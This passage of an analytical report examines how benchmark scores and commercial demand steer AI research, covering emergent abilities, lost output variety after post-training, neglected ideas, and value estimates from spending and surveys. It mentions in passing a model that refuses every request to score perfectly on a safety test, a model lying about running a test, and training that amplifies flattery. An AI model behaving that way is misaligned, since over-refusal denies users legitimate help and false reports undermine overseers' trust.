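Epoch AI's staff know the models well, and Ho guessed that he used AI more than 99% of people do, so slow adoption is unlikely to explain why the group still does some tasks itself. It started to automate its basic charts once a model could make them reliably, but the models' work on the other tasks isn't good enough. In an ordinary company, slow adoption may be the bigger obstacle, especially for simple tasks that models already do well. Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that many businesses find its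 models useful, although some may be paying for experiments that won't last.

### What this means for premise 4

Premise 4 is correct that a high score isn't the same as usefulness, but the difference is mostly one of degree. Scores overstate how much finished work a model can do, and they aren't a reliable way to choose between two leading models for a particular job. Over longer periods, though, models have become better at paid work as their scores have risen, so researchers who pursue higher scores aren't wasting their effort.

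There is less evidence that commercial pressure reaches research through scores. Epoch AI expected developers to put more effort into coding than writing, partly because coding is more lucrative. The United States has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs with median pay of around $70,000, so total pay for coding is roughly nine times as large. But good writing is also harder to measure, so developers might favour coding even if both paid the same.

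If developers aimed at benchmarks of paid work, such as the Remote Labor Index or GDPx, instead of competition mathematics, their models would probably become more useful to customers. But research would also follow market demand more closely, and that demand leaves out people who can't pay. More realistic tests can therefore make scores a better guide to market value, even if market value differs from social value as much as before.

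## Abilities and ideas that no score rewards

Developers can neglect valuable things that no score rewards (premise 5). If nobody measures a model's useful behaviour, a later round of training can weaken it without anyone noticing. Researchers may also drop a promising idea because its first results are poor. Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict both, since people shift their effort towards whatever is rewarded. Neglected behaviours are much easier to study than neglected ideas, because researchers can compare a model before and after training but can't observe what an abandoned idea would have led to.

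### Learning from examples in a prompt

Some of the most useful behaviours of language models are emergent, such as learning a pattern from a few examples. If someone types "sea: mer, dog: chien, bread:", a large model will usually continue with "pain", the French for bread, even though the prompt never mentions French or translation. In pre-training, its developer trained it only to predict text. But the internet is full of word lists, tables and exercises that repeat a pattern, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few entries predicts the rest better.

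*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that OpenAI's GPT-3 could do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Most of the evidence came from existing benchmarks, so scores helped people notice a behaviour that nobody had aimed for.

Researchers disagree about whether such abilities appear suddenly as models grow. For example, GPT-3 could reliably add two-digit numbers, while the next-largest model in its series did so only about half the time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many such jumps. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of them come from the way tests are scored.

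Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives no credit unless every digit is right. If three successively larger models get each digit right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, they will get the whole answer right about 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time. The score seems to jump suddenly even though the ability improves steadily.

This explains much of the suddenness, but addition is still an ability nobody set as a goal. The strict score is also reasonable, since an accountant can't use a sum with one wrong digit. But a developer who uses an all-or-nothing metric can miss an ability until it is nearly complete.

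Later training can also weaken abilities like this. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports a loss of "in-context steerability", which is how far material in the prompt can shift a model's answers.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Variety is one of the best-studied qualities that training can reduce without users noticing. Someone who asks for one story can't tell that thousands of other people got nearly the same one.

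For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) had four small models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI write 20,000 stories, using prompts such as "Write a story". About 51% of the stories mentioned a lighthouse, and about 27% included the name Elias, which was about 900 times as common as in contemporary novels. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88% of the stories. Short prompts mostly show what a model does by default, although Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex ones.

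Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used more realistic requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots, chose 100 of them and had each model answer each question 50 times. To measure how similar the answers were, they converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones are close to 0. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the answers formed two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

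Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question this result in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They point out that a similarity score of 0.8 looks high only when compared with scores for answers to unrelated questions. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggested.

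Schaeffer and colleagues also corrected the account of the metaphors, and their correction makes the models look more repetitive. Of the answers from 43 of the original models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so their answers might be just as repetitive, but neither study had human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online but suspected that AI had written most of them.

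One kind of test doesn't need a comparison with humans, because the right amount of variety is known. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same option more than 94% of the time.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared people's stories with those of ten models, using 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur writers. An automated judge, which agreed with human judges 82% of the time, was given one story and picked which of two others had the more similar narrative. It picked a person's story over a model's only 31% of the time when the first story was by another person, and only 9% to 17% of the time when the first story was by a model.

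Stories by different companies' models also resembled one another, so the fact that one author varies less than a crowd doesn't fully explain the similarity. Asking for variety helped only a little. Thennal and Hatzel showed models the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, but the results were still much alike. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success with metaphors. When they told models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the number of distinct ideas hardly rose.

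### Where training removes variety

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ in meaning at each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the models' training data and intermediate versions. They gave each version prompts from 15 tasks and collected 16 answers to each prompt.

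Post-training had up to three stages. The model first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs in which one answer was better, and finally was trained with reinforcement learning. The "Think" version reasons at length before it answers, while the "Instruct" version answers directly. The table shows how much variety was left after each stage, as a share of the variety the model had after pre-training.

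| Version | After imitation | After learning from pairs | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | 93% |

The versions that had only reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, but they were much less capable. They solved 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. An AI judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to those of the original model more than 97% of the time, while the versions with only reinforcement learning did no better than the original.

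Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on one programming test, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. Less variety among wrong answers matters little to a customer who wants working code, but a novelist who wants ten different plots loses a lot when good answers become more alike.

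Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave a larger Olmo model the openings of 3,023 stories from The New Yorker and compared its continuations with the originals. About 20% of sentences in the originals expressed conflict, compared with 47% in the model's continuations before post-training and 7.5% afterwards. The share of emotionally neutral sentences rose from 13% before post-training to 45% afterwards, compared with 29% in the originals.

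Li and colleagues say this left the model further from human writing than it had been before post-training, but their own figures show otherwise. The gap in conflict shrank from 27 points to 12.5, and the gap in neutral sentences stayed at 16. They are right that training went past the human level and made the stories blander than the originals. They didn't ask readers to judge the stories, so we don't know how much readers would mind.

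### Was variety lost because nobody scored it?

Several other causes fit the evidence better, including the taste of the people who rate answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that raters tend to prefer conventional answers, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Training can amplify a mild preference for the river metaphor, just as it amplifies one for flattery. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer and found that preference models were less accurate when the answers were of similar quality. Training can therefore favour one answer even when people rate the alternatives as equally good.

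Training a model to copy other models also reduces its variety. The Think model was trained to imitate about 2.3 million examples written by just two other AI models, and it lost most of its variety at that stage. The Instruct model learned from a wider range of sources and lost less at first.

The lighthouses are harder to explain. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data for Olmo 3's post-training, and only about 4% contained any of the 11 words. Many of the rest involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid such material, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. If so, legal and commercial caution may be part of the cause, but nobody has tested the idea.

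The lack of a score probably didn't cause this loss of variety, though it helps explain why developers didn't stop it. The loss isn't inevitable, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied. It doesn't require the pursuit of profit either, because the Allen Institute, which trained Instruct, is a non-profit, although it used some text from OpenAI's commercial models. Reinforcement learning alone removed the least variety, even though it resembles practising for a benchmark more than the other training stages do.

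Customers may not correct the problem by themselves. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a study in which an AI assistant seemed to make individual writers more creative but made their stories more alike. The loss of variety is an externality that falls on readers, so a writer who pays for the assistant has little reason to demand a fix.

### Ideas that find a second use

The other kind of neglect is the subject of *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, which Lotfi and colleagues presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Their argument has five steps:

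1. Ideas often become important for a purpose other than their first one, which is exaptation.
2. This can happen only if people keep the idea alive while it looks uncompetitive.
3. Benchmark scores now largely decide which work researchers publish, fund and notice.
4. The field therefore loses ideas whose value would have appeared later. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax".
5. The loss matters most for alignment and safety, because nobody yet knows exactly what to measure.

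Something that develops for one purpose can later serve another. In early mammals, bones that had worked the jaw became part of the middle ear. The mathematical core of backpropagation, the method that works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network, appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors, with no mention of neural networks.

Lotfi and colleagues support the next three steps with cases from AI. Around 2000, many researchers turned from neural networks to support vector machines, which sort examples into categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Support vector machines did better on the benchmarks of the time, but neural networks overtook them once researchers had more data and faster chips. The LSTM, a neural network with a memory for long sequences, appeared in 1997 and attracted little attention for about a decade before it powered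 voice assistants.

Their third case is the generative adversarial network (GAN) of 2014, in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Its inventors didn't claim that it produced better images than existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

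These are mostly cases of late recognition, not exaptation, because all three inventions succeeded at roughly the jobs they were designed for. The GAN was hardly neglected. Choosing support vector machines was also reasonable at the time, and more work on neural networks in 2000 might have achieved little without the chips that came later.

The clearest exaptations in the paper, meaning technologies that were later put to a new use, had already succeeded in their original use. Graphics chips, which made large neural networks practical, were first sold for drawing images on screens. U-Net, a network that later became central to AI image generators, was designed to outline structures in medical images, and it won a competition for tracking cells. In both cases, a market or a benchmark rewarded something that turned out to have a more important use.

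The effort of starting again is better evidence for the third step. An established method comes with years of tuning and specialized software, and researchers developing a new one have to recreate much of that to get a comparable score. Neural translation systems existed by 1997 but didn't displace statistical ones for almost two decades. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks then helped to establish the neural systems.

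### A maze where aiming for the goal fails

Joel Lehman, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier studied the same problem in software. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Kenneth Stanley had a computer evolve controllers for simulated robots in a maze. Each generation consisted of slightly altered copies of the best-scoring robots.

Suppose the exit is 2 metres north of the start, behind a wall, and the only way round the wall begins with a 10-metre corridor to the east. If robots are scored on how close they finish to the exit, one that drives into the wall and stops 1 metre from the exit scores very well. One that gets halfway along the corridor finishes more than 5 metres from the exit and scores badly. The computer copies the first robot and discards the second, although only the second was on a route to the exit.

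Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards robots for finishing where earlier robots hadn't. Driving into the wall earns a smaller reward as more robots do it, so robots that explore the corridor start to score higher, and eventually one reaches the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, and the search that aimed for the exit succeeded in 3.

The experiment proves that a sensible measure of progress can prevent success, but not that research is like this maze. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, novelty search did hardly better than aiming for the exit, because robots could keep finding new places outside. Researchers can also keep finding new things to try, and a failed project costs far more than a failed simulation. Lehman and Stanley still had a goal, since they needed to recognize when a robot reached the exit, even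 though they didn't use that goal to choose robots.

### Why safety might suffer most

Lotfi and colleagues think benchmarks worked for questions whose answers don't depend on who asks. A photograph contains a bird or it doesn't, and the rules of Go are fixed. Whether a model is aligned, interpretable or safe is a different kind of question, they argue, because people have to decide what those words should mean.

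Fairness is a good example. If two groups of prisoners reoffend at different rates, a risk score that means the same thing for both groups will generally give false alarms at different rates. An error-free score would avoid this conflict, but real scores make errors. More data won't settle which kind of fairness matters more, and people who build a benchmark that measures only one kind have already chosen between them.

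Researchers risk improving a proxy measure before they know whether it tracks what they care about. For example, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test of refusing dangerous ones. Lotfi and colleagues add that governments are starting to build benchmark assumptions into regulation, which is harder to change than a research habit.

The two kinds of question differ less sharply than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Whether a model lied about running a test is as factual a question as whether a photograph contains a bird. Researchers never agreed on what intelligence was either, yet benchmarks still helped them build more capable systems. Lotfi and colleagues reply that they don't oppose measuring safety, only judging research mainly by the measurements before anyone has checked them. That warning is sensible, but their claim about safety is a prediction, because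 they have no evidence that safety research has lost more ideas than other fields.

### Success and invisible losses

The most obvious objection is that benchmark-driven research has been hugely successful. Lotfi and colleagues list AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, GPT-4 and AI image generators as examples. They answer that benchmarks "harvested" ideas from earlier, freer research, and that success at building capable systems doesn't guarantee success at making them safe.

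The point about harvesting is partly right, since researchers had kept working on neural networks for decades before the big victories. But backpropagation, the LSTM and the GAN all survived and are in use today. Every famous example is an idea that survived, because nobody can name one that disappeared without trace. These examples can therefore show that recognition came late, but not that benchmarks destroyed any ideas.

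A second objection is that nobody can observe lost innovations, so no evidence could ever refute the argument. Lotfi and colleagues compare this to conservation. Biologists can't say which extinct species would have proved essential, but most people accept that many species are worth protecting anyway. They also point to the narrowing of research topics, although they accept that it has other causes too.

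The comparison with extinct species exaggerates the danger in one respect, because researchers can still revive a neglected idea if it was published, as they did with the LSTM. The more serious losses are ideas that nobody had time to develop and experts who left the field without training successors.

Researchers could test the argument better than they have so far by comparing branches of AI that adopted benchmarks early with those that adopted them late, to see which produced more ideas that other fields later used. Budish and colleagues made a similar comparison between cancers with short trials and cancers with long ones.

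Finally, Lotfi and colleagues argue that following their proposals would waste some effort if they are wrong, but that the field may be discarding what it needs most if they are right. The same reasoning would justify almost any neglected project, so it is persuasive only for measures that require few resources. Whether it applies here depends on the details of the proposals.

### Judging research in more than one way

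Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but not rely on them alone. Their main proposal is that conferences run several rankings side by side. Suppose reviewers give three papers scores out of 10, and the conference can accept only two.

| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark result | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |

A conference that uses the average accepts B and C. One that takes the best paper from each list accepts A and B, so the most original paper gets in. The only drawback is that C is left out.

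They also suggest choosing at random among submissions of about equal merit, as some research funders already do, and treating strong disagreement among reviewers as a possible sign of an important new idea. Unfashionable work would get protection for a limited time, and someone would later check what came of it. They admit that nobody can tell in advance which neglected ideas are worth funding, so some of the money would go to failures.

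The best historical support for these proposals comes from machine translation. Researchers in that field had their own conferences and standards, and some of them developed attention, a way for a model to pick out the relevant parts of a text. Attention later became the basis of most leading language models and part of AlphaFold2. Translation researchers also had benchmarks, but these differed from those used in other fields, so having several communities with different scores may protect variety about as well as having one community with no scores.

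A new score can also become another target. ARC's creators hoped their series of tests would encourage new approaches, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are sceptical and say it gave researchers another leaderboard to compete on. A ranking for novelty could have the same problem if authors learned to make ordinary work sound unusual.

### Famous problems as a benchmark

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm the subject by using famous problems as a benchmark. The mathematicians, including Terence Tao, accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding.

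Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for advancing mathematical understanding, because the person who solved it usually had to invent new ideas and could then explain them to others. Failed attempts were useful too, and those on Fermat's Last Theorem helped to build modern number theory. An AI system can solve a problem without adding to people's understanding if it produces a proof that a computer can check but people can't follow.

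The strongest answer is that a proof is worth far more than a benchmark score. A high mark on an old exam adds nothing to human knowledge, while a proof settles a question permanently and establishes every result that had assumed the answer. Mathematicians can also study a proof to understand the solution after it has been found. Tao did this in July 2026 in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, after someone used an AI model to show that a long-standing conjecture in algebra was false.

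This answer is convincing about the solutions, which are clearly worth having, but less so about the years of attempts that now won't happen, because nobody knows what else they would have produced. Companies also get headlines for solving a problem but very little attention for explaining the solution, so mathematicians will probably have to do most of the explaining.

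## The case that customers steer AI well, and what other funding has produced

A market can neglect valuable research and still direct AI better than any alternative would. Defenders of commercial AI point out that people who pay for a product show they find it useful, often for reasons nobody else could have known. If it disappoints them, they can switch to a competitor. The revenue can also pay for research that has no customers yet, including some kinds that critics think companies neglect.

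### What business spending reveals

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that planners can't collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances. The manager of a call centre knows which questions callers ask most and what a wrong answer costs. The manager would struggle to pass all of this on to a ministry choosing AI projects, but can try a chatbot and keep paying for it if it works.

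This may have happened in 2026. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, studied spending by American businesses that use Ramp, an expense-management company. Customer support's share of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October.

Spending is better evidence of usefulness when customers are free to leave. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue came without a long-term commitment. Even so, more than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September, and about 250 of them spent at least $10 million. A company would probably make someone justify spending $10 million, though it might waste $50,000 on an experiment.

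However, very large companies can be careless about spending that is a small share of their budgets. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that half of the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 a year, but that Anthropic accounted for less than 0.1% of their expenses in the third quarter. For a company that spends $20 billion a year, 0.1% is $20 million. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI's own research found no correlation between companies' use of AI and their revenue per employee. Revenue per employee varies so much between industries that the variation could easily hide a real benefit, but the finding still weakens the argument that spending proves usefulness.

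The customers who steer AI are also a small and unusual group. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. The median business in the group spends $10,200 per employee on AI each month, 625 times as much as the median business overall. Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Kharazian could classify. Their spending may therefore be an excellent guide to what they find useful, but developers can learn very little from it about what a school or a small shop needs.

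### What users would want for giving it up

Most people who use chatbots pay nothing, so revenue can't measure how much they benefit. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated their consumer surplus by asking 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person considered one amount, which the researchers picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each amount gave them a demand curve, and the area under the curve gave them an average value per user. In March 2026 that average was $124.50 a month:

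$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

The same method had given $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* later estimated the total for July 2026 at $183 billion. The average value per user fell slightly after March, so the increase came from new users.

If the estimate is roughly right, companies capture only a small share of the value they create, as Arrow's theory predicts, and users gain far more. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue from consumers and businesses worldwide is about $35 billion, a fifth of the estimated surplus in the United States alone. This is strong evidence against the view that commercial AI has been mostly worthless to the public.

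But the typical user values chatbots at much less than the average. Half would give up every chatbot for a month for about $11. The average is high largely because 12% refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, or about $83 billion of the total. At most about 270 people saw the $500 offer, so nearly half of the estimate depends on the answers of roughly 33 people. Some of them may need AI for their jobs and value it at far more than $500, in which case the estimate is too low. Others may have refused because no real money was on offer.

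A high valuation can also reflect dependence. Someone who confided in GPT-4o every night might have refused $500 to give it up for a month, whether or not it was good for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out addiction and effects on anyone other than the user.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) starts from what people do online instead of what they say in a survey. For a small improvement, it values a chatbot at roughly the efficiency gain multiplied by the value of the time a household already spends on the activity. Suppose a household spends 10 hours a month on tasks that a chatbot makes 10% more efficient, and an hour is worth $20. The benefit is about $20 a month. To reach the survey's average of $124.50 at the same rate, the household would have to spend about 62 hours a month on those tasks. That average is plausible for heavy users, or for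 people who use AI to do things they couldn't do before, but it looks high for anyone else.

We can't use any of these figures to judge the direction of innovation, because nobody can survey the users of AI systems that companies didn't build. A surplus of $172 billion could have come from the best possible choice of projects or from a choice that missed out on twice as much.

### Falling prices and customers who leave

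Competition has helped make AI much cheaper. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running models on three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. Their evidence for competition is that prices fell faster for closed models than for open-weight ones. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition had already brought its price close to the cost of running it.

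For the most capable models, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that running costs rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because developers made the models bigger and had them reason for longer. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices had fallen about 600-fold since 2020, but that prices for flagship models had not clearly declined. People with little money therefore get access to better AI every year, but always some way behind the customers who pay most.

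Businesses don't always want the model with the highest benchmark score. The average price that Ramp's customers paid for a million tokens fell 41% from its peak in March 2026, to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had cut their prices, but some businesses had also made a cheaper model the default for their staff because it was good enough. Developers who pursued benchmark records regardless of price would lose these customers, so in this case commercial pressure discourages the benchmark chasing that critics say it causes.

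Customers also change suppliers quickly, so a company whose product disappoints can't count on keeping them for long. Ramp (2026) reported that OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses peaked at 36.8% in December 2025. By April it had dropped to 32.3% and Anthropic was ahead with 34.4%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). By October both had grown again, and SpaceXAI had gone from 4.1% to 6.3% in one month.

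Customers have corrected designers' mistakes before. In the 1970s, some banks gave their cash machines human names such as Tilly the Teller and had them greet customers conversationally. Machines with a few plain options replaced them, and people used those far more. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave this example in Quartz's *The AI benchmark race has a winner. It just isn't you*, and he thinks today's developers are repeating the mistake with chatbots that seem human. If he is right, customers may correct it again, but cash machines were easier to judge because customers knew within a minute whether they had their money.

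### Company-funded science

Companies have also paid for science that they could hardly charge for. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a problem that had frustrated biochemists for half a century. DeepMind put its predictions for more than 200 million proteins online for free. Arrow expected private companies to neglect this kind of basic research, and Google could afford it largely because of its search advertising.

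Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, write that the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to research conceived, carried out and funded inside a corporate laboratory. That gives the company too much credit. Half of the prize was for David Baker's work at a university, and to train AlphaFold, DeepMind relied on about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had worked out over decades, mostly with public money.

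The 2026 proofs in mathematics had even less of a market. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. Nobody buys theorems, so a company that cared only about next year's sales would seem to have no reason to work on them.

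Publicity is an obvious reason, though. Both problems were famous, and Anthropic released its proof in the same month as its IPO. A few days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each published, on the same day, a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of computation. This looks like the crowding that Hopenhayn and Squintani describe.

AlphaFold is a somewhat better example of research driven by curiosity, since few people outside biology had heard of protein folding and DeepMind worked on it for years. But it also had an obvious use in drug development. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it held back the code for six months, while its sister company Isomorphic Labs was already using the system to design drugs.

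Both motives are probably present. A mathematician at Anthropic can care about prime numbers while the executives who approve the computing budget care about impressing customers and recruits. The motive doesn't change whether the proof is true, but it affects what gets funded next. A company that wants publicity will choose famous problems, and may lose interest when another proof no longer makes headlines. It also has little reason to pay for the understanding that the Fields medallists said was the real goal.

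### Where payment is a poor guide

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that over half of the population uses AI in some countries, but that the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Some people in these regions who don't use AI could use a free chatbot if they had a reliable internet connection. Others need products that no company has a reason to develop for them.

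Even so, they can benefit from products made for someone else. Karen Panetta, who complained that investors ignore robotic pets for people with Alzheimer's disease, also told Quartz that investment in factory robots has made consumer robots practical by making sensors cheaper and batteries lighter. A planner who had funded robotic pets instead of factory robots in 2010 might have ended up with bad, expensive pets. But someone still has to pay a team to turn the cheaper parts into something that calms a confused patient.

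Payment can also be a poor measure of usefulness when the buyer isn't the user. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports on a representative survey of Korean workers. AI reduced the time their work took, but the time they saved had almost no correlation with how much more they produced. They mostly took the benefit as leisure during working hours. An employer who pays for the software and sees no extra output may cancel it, even though the workers are better off. An employer may also keep buying software that tracks every keystroke, although the staff hate it.

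Some harm falls on people who neither buy nor use the product. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) presents a model in which cheap AI-written content makes it harder for readers to find good work. Suppose cheap AI-written guidebooks save 1,000 undemanding readers $3 each, but 500 others each lose $8 worth of time looking for a reliable one. The harm totals $4,000 and the benefit $3,000, yet nobody who makes or buys the cheap guidebooks has a reason to stop. In the model, falling costs can reduce total welfare, but only if readers mind the clutter enough, and the mathematics doesn't show that real readers do.

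Buyers may also be unable to judge quality. Even the experienced programmers in METR's first trial wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. Most people are far less qualified to judge medical or legal advice than those programmers were to judge a coding tool, and they may never find out that an answer was wrong. This may help explain why engineers, who can run a program to see whether it works, are the biggest buyers of AI. Independent tests and reviews help, but many of the benefits of a reliable test go to people who don't pay for it, so the market will probably supply too few reliable tests.

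### AI that other money has paid for

These weaknesses matter only if another source of money does better. The table compares five alternatives, which differ greatly in size.

| Project | Money | Goal | Result | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss public institutions | A fully open public model | Good for its size, but weak on some key tasks | Over 4 million downloads in a year |
| Olmo | A non-profit, with philanthropic and government support | Open models for research | Public training data and intermediate versions | Mostly by researchers |
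| Chinese open-weight models | Technology companies and a hedge fund, with state encouragement | Wide adoption, related sales and national influence | Cheap, capable models that anyone can run | Widespread, but limited among American businesses |
| Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion from investors | Safe superintelligence as the first product | No product by late 2025 | None outside the company |
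| AMI Labs | About $1 billion from investors | Models that learn how the physical world works | Too early to judge | Little so far |

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed the language model Apertus with the national supercomputing centre. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages and published its data, code and methods, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Open weights, open data, open science*. A company that chose languages by revenue would probably have included far fewer. In Ticino, the country's Italian-speaking canton, a specially trained version is used for in-house translation, according to the initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*.

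Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that, after a year, weaknesses on key tasks still limited Apertus's competitiveness. Its 4 million downloads are hard to compare with ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, because one person can download a model many times, or once for a whole company. Comparing Apertus with commercial models is also unfair because the Swiss researchers had a tiny fraction of the money. Their results may reflect how much effort went into the model more than what that effort was aimed at.

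The researchers' partnership with a company lends some support to Hayek's argument, though. In September 2026 they made Apertus 1.5 available in Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss company Proton. *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* (Anchisi, 2026) reports that this gave them direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. They had therefore worked for a year without information that a commercial developer gets every day.

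Olmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, has been most useful to researchers who study AI models. Three of the studies on the loss of variety in AI writing used its models or training data, because researchers could examine each stage of training separately. Leading companies don't usually publish the material needed for this. Such a model could have large social value even if nobody used it for everyday tasks such as writing emails, but its revenue would reflect almost none of that value.

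Universities have a much longer record. Chesterman and Loy credit them with insulin therapy, the early internet, the technology behind mRNA vaccines and Google's original algorithm. Chesterman and Loy also describe how deep learning has revived the search for antibiotics, a field that had seemed commercially hopeless. Researchers at MIT found halicin, one of the best-known candidates, in 2020.

Publicly funded academics don't need to find customers, but they still need to impress someone. Chesterman and Loy describe a system already strained by the need to "publish or perish". Benchmark scores also count at conferences, as they do at product launches. A young researcher who needs a permanent job may be no freer to spend five years on an unfashionable idea than an OpenAI employee is.

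According to the essay on Schneier on Security, Chinese developers give away smaller and more efficient models, partly because American restrictions limit their access to advanced chips. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open-weight models from all countries offered the best value at low and medium prices, while closed models had the best scores. Open-weight models have almost certainly helped people who couldn't afford the leading models.

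The pursuit of profit also played a part in producing these models. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, sells cloud computing, and a free model can bring it customers. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Commercial models may also help their open competitors improve. Fried reports that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and some outside experts think many of them were using Claude's answers to train other models.

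Ramp estimates that at most 6.4% of the businesses that buy AI through it use open models. The true figure could be lower, because Ramp counts businesses that pay for services offering a choice of open and closed models. But the count may miss businesses that download a model and run it on their own computers.

Investors sometimes fund open-ended research that won't lead to sales soon, as they did at Safe Superintelligence and AMI Labs. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, raised money without a product and planned to work on superintelligence without the distraction of selling anything along the way. Yann LeCun, who had led Meta's fundamental AI research, started AMI Labs because he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

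Investment in companies like Safe Superintelligence is consistent with the claim that investors pay for private return. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025. If they thought it had a 2% chance of becoming a $2 trillion company, it was worth $40 billion to them, more than that valuation. The same calculation wouldn't justify investing in a better translation tool for a small language, because even complete success wouldn't bring in much money.

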